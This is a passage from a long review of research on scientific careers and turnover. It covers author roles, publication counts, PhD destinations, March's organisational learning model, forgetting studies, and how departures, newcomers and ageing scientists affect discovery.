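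In *Task specialization across research careers*, Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020) examined how such roles relate to career length in medicine and the life sciences. They used 70,694 papers that stated what each author did to build a model that predicts an author's tasks from details such as their position in the author list, the number of coauthors and the years since their first paper. They then applied the model to 6.2 million papers by 222,925 authors.

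People 5 to 14 years past their first paper fell into three profiles. Leaders designed studies and wrote papers, specialists ran experiments and analysed data, and supporting scientists scored low on most tasks, though they may still have been lead author on some papers. Fifteen years after their first paper, 84% of the leaders were still in the data, compared with 30% of the specialists and 16% of the supporting scientists.

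Among people whose careers lasted at least 30 years, 98% had been specialists, mainly doing experiments, in their first five years, so starting out this way was not a sign of a short career. Still mainly doing this work later on was associated with a shorter career. Women were less likely to have moved into leading roles: 27% were leaders in years 5 to 14, compared with 43% of men.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a person's role. The records ended in 2017, so nobody who started after 2002 could have reached year 15. If specialists were more common among recent starters, more of them would seem to have left. The model also uses seniority to predict tasks, so staying longer can make someone look like a leader. A person who leaves in year six is classified only by papers from years five and six, while someone who stays also has papers from years 13 and 14, when scientists are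 more likely to lead.

Robinson-Garcia and colleagues also excluded everyone with fewer than five papers, whom they called transient, so their results cannot show how specialisation affects people who leave after one or two papers.

### Longer publication lists without more output

Larger teams also change what we can infer from an author's name on a paper. If 1,000 researchers write 1,000 papers with three authors each, the average researcher has three papers. If the same 1,000 papers have five authors each, the average rises to five, although the group has produced nothing more.

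*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) tested whether this explains the longer publication lists of young researchers. The main analysis covers the first ten years of publishing for 90,735 people, and the largest alternative sample has more than 200,000. All worked mainly in North America, western Europe, Australia or New Zealand.

Leibel divides the credit for a paper among its authors, giving the first author the largest share and the last author the second largest. On a three-author paper, the first author gets 61%, the last 28% and the middle one 11%. On a six-author paper, the first author gets 41%. A researcher who is first author of four three-author papers therefore has about the same total credit, 2.4, as one who is first author of six six-author papers.

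The table compares people who started in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014.

| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output adjusted for co-authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental sciences | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

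Leibel repeated the analysis with different databases and different rules for sharing credit. The rise in chemistry disappeared, but the fall in the life sciences remained. However, adjusted output doesn't measure effort. A paper may take more work now than in the 1990s, which would also be a reason to have more authors.

As teams grow, the added places in author lists can go to established researchers, who then appear on more papers, or to people who would not have been authors before. Leibel's results concern established researchers, because the study deliberately leaves out people who published for less than ten years, and even a supporting analysis requires at least five. It therefore can't show whether people who leave early contribute less to each paper than they used to.

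Still, as teams grow, authorship becomes weaker evidence that someone has started a research career, because a student who doesn't plan to stay in research can meet a two-paper minimum by doing a smaller share of the work on each paper.

### From the university to other work

To find out where people go, researchers have to ask them or link them to employment records. *Wrapping it up in a person* (Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2015) linked records from eight American universities to census data to follow people who had worked on funded research projects and received doctorates in 2009–2011. Almost 40% went into industry, where they were especially likely to work at large, high-paying establishments.

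According to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, 38% were in the private sector and 4% in the public sector within a year. The summary says the other 57% or so "remained in industry", which is almost certainly a mistake for "academia". Many of those would have been in temporary postdoctoral posts, so the share in academia probably fell later.

Mathematicians and computer scientists earned the most in the year after the doctorate, and biologists the least. A postdoc therefore probably meant a larger loss of income for a computer scientist than for a biologist, which may help explain why people in some fields leave sooner.

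*Obtaining a PhD in Portugal* (Ramos and Ferreira, 2025) gathers results from several other countries. The table shows them alongside the figures for the eight universities.

| People with doctorates from | Time since doctorate | In academia | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight American universities | Up to one year | About 57% | 38% private sector, 4% public sector |
| United Kingdom | 3.5 years | Almost 30% | About 20% industry, about 20% medical jobs |
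| United States, science, engineering and health | 10–14 years | Less than half | More than half |
| University of Toronto | Not given | Slightly over half | Nearly 30% industry |

"Academia" covers different jobs in each row. In Toronto it includes administrators, and only 23% of the graduates had tenured or tenure-track posts. In the United Kingdom, 30% of those in academia were university researchers, or about 9% of all the graduates. The other 70% were "teaching professionals", a group that probably includes lecturers who also do research. Most of these figures come from surveys with low response rates, and people who have left academia may be harder to find.

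Ramos and Ferreira used official records to follow 5,819 people who started doctoral scholarships in Portugal between 1995 and 2012. Of those who graduated, 63% were doing research and development in 2020, and almost half worked in higher education. Some of the other 37% had probably moved abroad and may still have been doing research there, but the records cover only work in Portugal.

In the official survey for 2020, only 8% of the doctorate holders living in Portugal worked in business, while 77% worked in higher education and 13% for the state. A Portuguese graduate who can't find a university post therefore has fewer chances than an American one to continue research in a company. The number of academic staff had been stable for about 20 years, so many graduates competed for temporary fellowships.

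Some leavers stay close to research without doing it themselves. *What will you do after?* describes people with doctorates who work for funding agencies or academic societies, train students, or build research tools.

### How many wanted to stay

A high R₀ does not show how many people leave against their wishes. A commentary in Discover Magazine points out that some graduates never wanted to be professors, and that Larson and colleagues did not estimate how many.

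A survey that Roy and colleagues cite allows a rough guess at how many graduates leave by choice and how many leave for lack of posts. Fewer than half of the 3,253 graduate students surveyed said they wanted a long-term academic career. If the same were true of engineers, fewer than 50 of every 100 graduates would want to stay, and about 12 would get tenure-track posts. Up to 38 would then miss out on a post they wanted, while more than 50 would prefer other work. The survey was not limited to engineers, and some who wanted an academic career might have been happy with a research post below professor. Still, both groups are large, so neither a shortage of posts nor personal choice alone is likely to explain most departures.

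The two causes are also hard to separate, because students who see how few posts there are may give up on staying before they apply for any. They would say in a survey that they wanted to leave, even if they would have stayed had there been more posts.

*A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* covers 781 neuroscientists who had finished their training and worked in science or related jobs in 2017. Those who prioritized pay or varied work were more likely to be outside academia. Those who had stayed in academia were more accepting of the promotion and tenure system, and reported more support from faculty during their postdoctoral years. Among those who had left, people with a strong interest in research were more likely to be doing it.

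The neuroscientists described their past and present interests in a single survey, so someone who failed to get a faculty post may have remembered wanting it less than they really had. The difference in support also makes decisions to leave harder to interpret. A postdoc who chose to leave because nobody helped her apply for jobs might have chosen differently with better support.

### Funding cuts and later exits

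The engineering figures end in 2021, and the Portuguese scholarship holders started their doctorates by 2012, so these studies cannot show how more recent changes in research funding and hiring have affected careers.

Publication records are slow to reflect such changes. Suppose a postdoc loses her funding in 2026 and publishes her last paper in 2027. Under the five-year rule that Zhao and colleagues used, nobody could count her as having left until the end of 2032. Until then, we would know how much money the funder planned to withdraw, but not how many people had left. Universities may find other money for some of the affected researchers, or protect current staff by admitting fewer doctoral students. In that case, the cut would first reduce the number of people entering science, and a few years later there might be fewer short careers.

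## Since 1990: What models and experiments say about turnover and shared knowledge

When a postdoc leaves a laboratory, her colleagues lose whatever she knew and never wrote down, such as how to keep a particular microscope aligned. But her replacement might know a method that nobody in the group has tried, or question an assumption that the others take for granted. Researchers in management and psychology have tried to work out when turnover destroys a group's knowledge and when it improves it, mostly by studying simulations, factories, shops and laboratory games rather than scientists.

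### A group that learns from its members

An influential model of this trade-off comes from March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. The model represents reality as a list of 30 yes-or-no questions. The organisation has 50 members, and each member's view on each question is equally likely to start out right, wrong or blank, so the average member starts out right on ten questions. The organisation also has a code, which stands for its shared rules, procedures and accepted beliefs, and which starts out blank.

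Learning then runs in both directions. Wherever the code has an answer and a member disagrees with it, the member switches to the code's answer with probability p₁ in each period. March calls this socialisation. The code, in turn, changes to match the members who are right on more questions than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagrees with the code on a question, the chance that the code changes is:

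1 − (1 − p₂)^k

Here p₂ sets how readily the code changes, and k is the number of better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and four of the five better-informed members disagree, k is three and the code has an 87.5% chance of changing.

Nobody in the model checks answers against reality. Members copy the code's answers, including the wrong ones. The code improves only because it copies members whose answers are more accurate overall than its own, though it copies their mistakes too.

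If nobody leaves, everyone ends up with the same beliefs, some of which may be wrong, and learning stops. March ran 80 simulations of the model and found that the final code was by far the most accurate when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them. Slow learners kept their own views long enough for the code to pick up the good ones. In groups that mixed fast and slow learners, most of the improvement came from the slow learners, though the fast ones benefited more from it.

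Turnover is another way to keep different views in the group. In March's model, each member has a probability p₃ of leaving in each period, and a newcomer with random beliefs immediately takes their place.

### What one newcomer can add

Suppose ten members and the code agree on all 30 questions and are right on 20. Without turnover, they will stay at 20 forever. The table shows what could happen if members start to leave.

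| Step | Right answers in the code | Right answers of the average member |
|---|---|---|
| All ten members agree with the code | 20 | 20 |
| One leaves, and the newcomer is right on ten questions | 20 | 19 |
| The newcomer adopts all the code's answers but one, where she is right and the code is wrong | 20 | 20.1 |
| The code copies her answer, and the other members follow | 21 | 21 |
| Another member leaves, and the next newcomer is right on ten questions | 21 | 19.9 |

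By the end, the code is better than it would have been without turnover, but the average member knows slightly less. One more useful newcomer would lift the average above 20, so the example alone does not show whether turnover raises or lowers it. In March's simulations, higher turnover consistently lowered members' average knowledge, because they had spent less time learning from the code.

Newcomers help because their views differ from the group's, even though they usually know less than the people they replace. Under March's rules, fewer than one newcomer in 20,000 would arrive with more correct answers than a code that is right on 20 of 30 questions. But if newcomers learn quickly (p₁ = 0.9), about 9% would be ahead of the code after one period, having adopted most of its answers and kept a correct one of their own. After two periods, only about 3% would still be ahead. So a newcomer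 is most useful during the short time between learning most of what the group knows and giving up every independent view.

This helps explain why the effect of turnover depends on the speed of socialisation. When members learned slowly from the code, they already disagreed enough, and turnover mainly removed people before they had learned much, so more turnover made the code less accurate after 20 periods. When members learned quickly, moderate turnover made the code more accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds several features of real organisations to the model, also finds that a low level of turnover helps and offsets some of the harm from fast socialisation.

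Turnover matters even more when the right answers change. March gave each answer a 2% chance of flipping per period. A code that started out entirely right and never changed would be right on about 72% of the questions after 20 periods and 56% after 50, which is little better than guessing. Without turnover, the codes in the simulated organisations also ended up little better than guessing, because once everyone agreed, there were no differing beliefs left to update them. When each member had a 10% chance of being replaced per period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

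March also concluded that, in a changing world, individuals do best if they have a secure place in an organisation where other people come and go. They therefore have a reason to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for others. German university institutes have roughly this structure, with a few permanent professors working with many people on short contracts, although the model is not evidence that professors created it for that reason.

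### What the model takes for granted

March's result depends on newcomers having views unrelated to the code. He points out that turnover would help much less if the organisation hired people who already agreed with it. Doctoral students have usually spent years studying their field's textbooks, and a professor may prefer applicants who share her approach. A student from another discipline is closer to the newcomer in the model.

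The organisation must also recognise who knows more than the code. Science relies on peer review and replication for this, but they are imperfect. A first-year student who is right about one thing but has no publications may struggle to persuade anyone.

The model also makes departures less disruptive than they really are. The code loses no knowledge when someone leaves, no post stands empty, and nobody spends time on training. The assumption that no knowledge is lost is fairly realistic for a published theorem, which remains in the library when its author retires, but much less so for the skill of growing a difficult cell line.

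Finally, the 30 questions are independent, so the code can adopt one good answer from a newcomer without changing the others. In a real experiment, a newcomer's idea for a better detector may require different software and a new way of preparing samples, in which case it is useful only if several other people change what they do.

### When people carry the memory

Carley (1992), in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, simulated organisations that faced a steady stream of similar but not identical problems. Each problem required several people, because it was too complex for one person to have or understand all the information. People made decisions from their own past experience. The organisation's memory consisted of what individuals remembered and who advised whom, so anyone who left took some of it with them.

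Carley compared teams with hierarchies. Teams generally learned faster and better, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, particularly when the task was hard to break into separate parts. One likely reason is that a manager who stays can keep using what she has learned about weighing advice, even after some of her advisers have left.

A laboratory whose professor stays for 30 years while students come and go resembles the hierarchy more than the team. Carley's results suggest that it would cope better with rapid turnover than a group of equals, but might learn less if everyone stayed.

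A laboratory can't use either simulation to work out how much turnover is too much. A period in March's model has no fixed length and could stand for a month or a decade, so the model's 10% turnover per period can't be directly compared with the 11% of American researchers who, according to Boothby and colleagues, stop publishing each year.

### How quickly do organisations forget?

American shipyards in the Second World War built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, and needed fewer hours per ship as they gained experience. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated how long the benefits of that experience lasted. The results implied that a yard kept about 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, about 3% would remain after a year without production (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03).

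Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reexamined the question using records from the US National Archives. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none. The records let him account for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard switches to a more complicated ship, its workers need more hours per ship even if they remember everything, so an analysis that ignores the switch will overestimate forgetting.

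Estimates from other industries differ widely. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) concluded that pizza franchises kept 47% of their knowledge over a month, while Benkard (2000) found that an aircraft manufacturer kept 61% of its experience over a year, or about 96% a month. Thompson's correction makes it hard to treat any of these figures as a general rate.

They are also weak evidence about turnover by themselves, because a firm can lose knowledge when its workers leave, when they get out of practice, or when its records disappear. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separated the first two causes using data on ambulance companies and their staff. Both contributed, and turnover had about twice the effect of skill decay.

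The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes a study of the production of two aircraft, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011. During strikes, supervisors and managers took the workers' places on the production line. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. This suggests that a plant can recover from an interruption if people who understand production stay involved. It is weaker evidence about turnover, since experienced workers normally come back after a strike.

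Hours per ship measure how efficiently people repeat a known task. Some laboratory work is similar, such as running the same chemical test thousands of times, but a research group also has to decide what to do next. Someone who knows why last year's experiment failed may save her colleagues months, and a production measure like hours per ship would not show that.

### Stores with and without strict procedures

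Written procedures can reduce the damage from turnover when the work is routine. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, analysed 48 months of data from a large retail chain's American stores. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But turnover had no negative effect in stores whose managers insisted on standard procedures, while it had a pronounced negative effect in stores whose managers tolerated deviations.

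In the first kind of store, a new employee can follow the same instructions as the person who left. In the second, much of the knowledge about how the store works is only in employees' heads. However, managers were not assigned to stores at random, and a manager who enforces procedures may also train people better.

Turnover may even help in some routine work. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) followed 30 divisions of one public agency and found that performance on tasks with strict rules rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. This loosely fits March's model, since people who follow the same rules may have few other sources of new ideas. However, Ton and Huckman found only that turnover did no harm in strict stores.

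Researchers have published more than 150 studies of workplace turnover and performance, and they disagree about whether the relationship is a straight line, a U or an inverted U. Zubanov's *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* develops a model that allows for all three and applies it to two retail firms. Turnover brought some benefits in only one of the firms, and its costs exceeded its benefits in both.

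*Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013), a meta-analysis that combined results from about 110 independent samples, also found that organisations with higher turnover tended to perform worse. The average correlation was −0.15, which means that differences in turnover account for about 2% of the differences in performance. Some of this small link may arise because people leave organisations that are already doing badly.

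Large effects in both directions can offset each other in an average like this. The average is also a poor guide to science because most workplaces in such studies need people to do familiar things reliably. A research group may gain a great deal from a new student's unusual idea about an experiment, even though most such ideas will fail, while a shop gains little from a new cashier's idea about how to take payments.

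### Wikipedia's new and experienced editors

Wikipedia is closer to research because its editors produce knowledge together, and most work on any one article only briefly. About two thirds of the people who edit featured articles, the English edition's highest grade, contribute to them only once.

Ransbotham and Kane (2011), in *Membership Turnover and Collaboration Success in Online Communities*, traced the histories of 2,065 featured articles on Wikipedia. They found that keeping the same editors helped up to a threshold and hurt beyond it. Articles with a mix of new and experienced contributors were more likely to reach featured status and less likely to lose it.

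Part of this pattern could arise even if newcomers improved nothing. An article on a subject in the news attracts new people, and experienced editors may join when it is nearly good enough to be nominated. A mixture of editors would then be a sign that an article was doing well. The sample also includes only articles that succeeded at some point, so it cannot show how often articles with the same mixture never succeeded.

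Groups of editors who coordinate work on a topic seem to suffer more from departures. *Exploring the Relationship between Membership Turnover and Productivity in Online Communities* followed 891 of these groups, called WikiProjects, and found that losing members significantly harmed their output. The difference makes sense if an article can do without a particular editor more easily than a project can do without its organiser.

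Wikipedia also keeps every earlier version of an article and a record of the discussion about it, so a new editor can find out why someone removed a sentence five years ago. Few laboratories document their decisions so thoroughly, and a failed experiment may leave no public trace. Wikipedia's editors also summarise what others have published, which is easier to check than a new discovery.

### Experiments that replace every member

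In a laboratory, researchers can replace a group's members on a schedule rather than wait for them to leave. Caldwell and Millen (2008, *Experimental models for testing hypotheses about cumulative cultural evolution*) asked participants to build either paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible or the tallest towers they could from uncooked spaghetti. They repeatedly replaced participants with new ones, who could learn from the people before them. Later participants generally built aeroplanes that flew farther and towers that stood taller than earlier participants did, even though nobody stayed throughout.

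So a group can accumulate knowledge despite losing every original member. The experiment does not show that the group did better because people left, since it had no comparison groups that stayed together. *Group learning curves* (Argote, Insko and colleagues, 1995) made that comparison with groups that folded origami figures. All the groups improved with practice, but those that kept losing members did worse than those that stayed intact, and the gap grew over time.

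These results are compatible. Suppose a stable group goes from 10 figures per round to 20, while a group with turnover goes from 10 to 15. The second group's improvement shows that knowledge can outlast the people who discovered it, even though turnover made the improvement smaller.

Paper aeroplanes are easier to learn from than most research, because a newcomer can see what a successful design looks like by examining it, and a test flight shows within seconds whether a change has worked. A doctoral student may wait a year to learn whether a change to an experiment worked, and by then the colleague who suggested it may have left.

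### Overlap, records, tasks and leavers

How much knowledge a group loses to turnover depends partly on whether people leave together or one at a time. Two laboratories might each have four researchers who stay for four years. One replaces a researcher every year, so a newcomer always joins three colleagues who already know the work. The other replaces all four at once, every four years. Average turnover is 25% a year in both, but the second laboratory's new researchers have only its records to learn from.

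Overlap helps only if the newcomer has time to learn and the experienced person has time to teach. Two weeks may be enough to explain where the files are but not how to interpret an ambiguous result. Overlap can also last too long. In March's model, newcomers who absorb the code completely have nothing left to add to it. This suggests that a long apprenticeship under one professor could preserve skills but make students less likely to question the professor's assumptions.

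Overlap matters less when good records contain what a newcomer needs. A shop that has handled thousands of refunds can write down how to do it, but researchers often don't know which details matter until someone fails to reproduce a result. Published papers also rarely list the approaches that failed. Shared code, raw data and laboratory notebooks would save a successor from having to rediscover some of this. But records can also preserve mistakes, as the organizational code does in March's model, and a strict protocol may discourage a newcomer from trying anything else.

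It is less clear how task complexity changes the effect of turnover. Routine tasks are easier to write down, which should make departures less harmful, and Ton and Huckman's strict stores fit that expectation. In Carley's simulations, turnover did the most damage to teams whose tasks could not be divided. But a complex problem may have more undiscovered solutions, which gives newcomers more to contribute. A long clinical trial probably needs its staff to stay, because changing procedure halfway through could ruin the results, whereas a group that has been stuck on a problem for years has more to gain from a new member.

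Turnover rates also count all departures equally. In Park and Shaw's meta-analysis, turnover was linked to worse performance when people resigned (a correlation of −0.15) but hardly at all when employers dismissed them (−0.01). Employers presumably try to dismiss people they can do without, while the people who resign include some they would have liked to keep.

A person's contacts may matter as much as their skills. The University of Arkansas' *Attention CEOs* reports researchers' prediction that a restaurant would suffer more from losing an employee who connected otherwise separate colleagues than from losing one whose contacts overlapped with other people's. In a laboratory, such a person might be a technician who knows both the engineers who built an instrument and the biologists who use it, though publication records might list her as a transient author.

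## Since 2009: Newcomers, departures and discovery in science

Researchers have also studied turnover among scientists themselves. They have examined what happened after leading scientists died, compared teams of past collaborators with teams of strangers, and measured whether fields with many older scientists take up fewer new topics. The best-known of these studies do not isolate the effect of short careers on a whole field's progress. Doing so would require comparing fields that differ only in how long people stay, but career lengths usually change along with funding, team sizes and the number of students.

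New people, new combinations of people and early exits often come together, but they can also occur separately:

| Event in a laboratory | Someone new to science | People who have not worked together before | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first-year student joins and nobody leaves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two professors write their first paper together | No | Yes | No |
| A postdoc leaves science after two years and the post stays empty | No | No | Yes |
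| A first-year student replaces that postdoc | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If someone in the laboratory in the last row then has a good idea, it is hard to tell whether it came from the student's fresh view or the new mix of colleagues. The postdoc's departure may have contributed only by making room for the student.

### The time it takes to reach the frontier

The main argument against short careers starts from the time scientists spend learning. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by training longer or specialising more narrowly. Either response reduces what one person can achieve alone, so scientists rely more on teams. The article appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009.

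Jones derived six predictions from this model and found evidence consistent with all of them in data on individual inventors. He argued that the model could also explain why doctorates were taking longer and why more academics were working together.

Jones did not test what happens when people leave early, but his argument has an implication for them. Suppose it takes 18 months to learn a field well enough to work at its frontier. Someone who stays for three years spends half of that time on frontier work, while someone who stays for ten years spends 85% of it there. If L is the learning time and T the length of the career, the share is:

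(T − L) ÷ T

The disadvantage of short careers also grows when researchers need longer to learn the work. The table compares two ways to fill one research post for 30 years.

| Time needed to learn the field | Frontier work from ten three-year careers | Frontier work from three ten-year careers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 years | 27 years |
| 18 months | 15 years | 25.5 years |
| 24 months | 10 years | 24 years |

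Every extra six months of learning per person takes five years of frontier work in total from the ten short careers, but only a year and a half from the three long ones. With short careers, colleagues also have to train ten newcomers instead of three.

The calculation is too harsh in treating learning time as wasted, because doctoral students run experiments and write papers while they learn. Specialisation can also shorten the time a newcomer needs. A statistician who joins a cancer trial can be useful within weeks, because others on the team already know the biology. But specialisation helps only if somebody stays long enough to understand how the parts fit together, so a team of specialists may cope well when most of its members have short careers, but badly when the few who coordinate them do.

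The burden itself may also be smaller than Jones thought. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes his explanation for why progress seems to have become harder, suggesting that research institutions might be using their money badly or that good ideas might face more obstacles on the way to becoming products. Slower growth alone is therefore weak evidence of how long scientists need to learn. A field can also become easier to enter when a new method makes much of the old knowledge unnecessary.

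### What collaborators lose when a leading scientist dies

The effect of a departure on a laboratory is hard to measure, because people often leave when the work is already going badly. Studying sudden deaths avoids much of this problem. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After the death, the collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

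According to MIT News, which described an early draft, current joint projects did not suffer, and the decline appeared only several years after the death. If the collaborators had mainly lost help carrying out the work, unfinished projects should have suffered first. The delay fits better with the loss of someone who supplied ideas for future work. In a later paper, two of the same economists note that the drop was largest for collaborators whose independent work was on topics similar to the star's.

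This is good evidence that losing a particular person can do lasting damage, even when the survivors can consult every published paper. But it concerns people with exceptional records, so it would be a mistake to apply the 5% to 8% to a postdoc who leaves after two years. The postdoc has had less time to build up knowledge that others depend on, and she can hand over her notes and answer questions afterwards.

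Junior researchers' departures are harder to study because few of them are accidental. *Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) instead compares laboratories with different kinds of staff in MIT's Department of Biology. To estimate how staff affect a laboratory's success, such comparisons have to account for the fact that a professor with a strong record can attract better students and more money. Even a reliable estimate of what an extra postdoc adds would not show what a laboratory loses when a new postdoc replaces an experienced one.

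### Outsiders who enter after the death

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61.

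They used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to find articles similar to each scientist's recent work. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields. They selected 31,142 similar subfields in which a comparable leading scientist was still alive, and compared how publishing changed in the two groups. The comparison accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the decline of an ageing topic.

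Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Together these changes imply an overall rise, because collaborators had written only about 11 of every 100 papers. Those 11 fall to about nine and the other 89 rise to about 97, for a total of roughly 105. The direct estimate for all papers was a rise of 5.2%, but it was imprecise.

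The 20.7% decline is much larger than the one in *Superstar Extinction*, partly because it covers only papers in the star's own subfields. A collaborator who moved to another topic would lower this count without publishing less overall.

The growth was strongest among highly cited papers. The additional papers addressed the subfield's central topics but drew on more recent research and seldom built on the dead scientist's work. They generally did not overturn earlier findings. A scientist's death could therefore bring new ideas into a subfield even as the people closest to that scientist became less productive.

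Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues stress that these outsiders were "not necessarily novice scientists". For example, an immunologist with 20 years of experience who moves into a neighbouring subfield counts as an outsider. The result therefore only partly supports Planck's picture of a new generation taking over.

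The study also provides little evidence about people with short careers. It could identify authors only if they were on the faculty of an American medical school or had received funding from the National Institutes of Health, so it could include trainees who later became professors but not those who left academia. Only 1.24% of the papers with identifiable authors came from scientists publishing for the first time, and the true share is probably higher because many beginners would have been missing.

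Deliberate obstruction seems unlikely to explain much of why outsiders waited, since in the five years before they died only three of the 452 scientists had sat on panels judging grant applications and only three had edited journals. The increase was largest where the scientist had been especially eminent, which suggests that others had not wanted to compete with someone so dominant. Tentative evidence also indicated that fewer outsiders came in when the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group.

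A postdoc's departure would not remove this kind of deterrent. In March's model, replacing any member can help if the newcomer thinks differently, but in the study by Azoulay and colleagues, the benefit followed the loss of one powerful person. A field whose leaders stay for 40 years while its students leave after three has plenty of turnover, but little of the kind they found useful.

### New colleagues without new careers

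Teams can gain a fresh view without anybody leaving science. *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a paper's coauthors had worked together before. Teams with less shared history tended to produce papers that were more original and influenced a wider range of disciplines, and the link was stronger in larger teams.

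A team can be fresh because it has new members or new links between members. If three old colleagues invite a stranger to join them, one of the four people is new to the group and three of the six pairs are new. If two established pairs join forces, everyone already has a familiar colleague on the team, but four of the six pairs are new. Zeng and colleagues found that new members were a better guide to originality than new links, so the stranger seems to matter more than the larger number of new pairs. They also found that teams did more original and multidisciplinary work when their members were early in their careers.

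This may be the best available argument that short careers have a benefit. When a student leaves after one paper, the team becomes fresh again because her replacement hasn't worked with the other members before. But a laboratory could get much the same effect by exchanging experienced researchers with another laboratory every few years. The link between early-career members and originality is a reason to recruit newcomers, but it doesn't show that they should leave soon afterwards.

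Original ideas may also lead to fresh teams. A chemist whose idea requires knowledge of astronomy has to find an astronomer, and the two have probably never worked together. Their paper then comes from a fresh team and reaches two disciplines, but the idea came before the team. A sample of published papers also leaves out groups of strangers who failed to agree on a project or gave up halfway. If strangers fail more often than old colleagues, their published papers make new collaborations look more rewarding than they are.

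### Do fields with older scientists change more slowly?

If newcomers bring new ideas, fields with many long-serving scientists might adopt fewer new ideas. Cui, Wu and Evans examined this in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), using Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of about 241 million articles. Their main results cover some 1.1 million people who had published at least ten papers over 20 years or more.

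The papers a scientist cited were about eight years old on average at the start of a career and 12 years old after four decades, an increase of about one month per year of publishing. If scientists cited exactly the same papers every year, the average age of those papers would rise by 12 months a year, so most scientists evidently keep reading. The average also ranges from about seven years in computer science to almost 13 in mathematics, where old proofs remain useful.

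Older scientists tended to return to familiar topics. They were also more likely to contrast their work with that of younger colleagues, which Cui and colleagues interpret as criticism. Scientists who worked with younger coauthors, changed institutions or took up new topics cited more recent work, so a university could encourage some renewal among the scientists it already employs.

Cui and colleagues found that fields with a larger share of veterans, scientists who had been publishing for at least 20 years, had a smaller share of new topics each year. A rise in the share of veterans predicted a later slowdown in new topics better than a slowdown predicted a later rise. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the order of events does not establish a cause. If a field is running out of promising questions, students may notice and go elsewhere several years before the number of new topics falls.

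The share of veterans also mixes arrivals with departures. Take a field of 1,000 scientists, 200 of them veterans:

| What happens next | Veterans | Everyone else | Share of veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 600 students join | 200 | 1,400 | 12.5% |
| 400 younger scientists leave and nobody replaces them | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| 400 younger scientists leave and 400 students replace them | 200 | 800 | 20% |

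Early exits can therefore raise the share of veterans or leave it unchanged, at least for some years. The link between veterans and new topics may be evidence about the value of recruitment, but we cannot infer from it that a field would benefit if its junior scientists left sooner.

Earlier research is mixed on how far older scientists fall behind. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) used professors' actual ages and found that from 41 onwards, the age of the literature they cited rose with their own. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, found that senior authors cited more older, foundational works but generally did not fall behind their junior colleagues. Both findings can be true if a senior scientist cites the latest results and also a classic from 1985, which raises the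 average age of the references. Milojević warned that older scientists who had moved to less prominent journals might behave differently from those in her sample.

A newer version of the work by Cui and colleagues appeared in *Science* in 2026. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that older scientists were better at connecting previously unrelated ideas, while younger ones were more likely to replace established ideas. A paper scores high on replacement when later papers cite it but not the work it built on. This score may reflect citation habits more than discovery. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that it ranks Iraq and Nigeria as the most disruptive countries in science.

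The *Science* paper also examined what happens when fewer senior people leave. It compared the age of references in American and British articles before and after compulsory retirement ended in the United States in 1994, and concluded that the change had caused American scientists to cite older literature.

Larrègue and Gingras found this unconvincing. The difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. Over a longer period, references grew older in both countries, with no visible break in 1994. In Web of Science, the average age of references between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years in American articles and 9.9 in British ones.

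Their objections leave little support for the claim that later retirement slowed the renewal of American science. A small effect is still possible. The end of compulsory retirement directly affected only the few professors who reached 70 each year and wanted to stay, so it would have taken a long time to change the average reference in a country's papers.

### Machine learning during the shift to deep learning

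A field can also change direction while most of its established scientists stay. In 2012, a program called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier systems. It used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and which displaced many older statistical methods within a few years. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) examined what happened to researchers already in the field.

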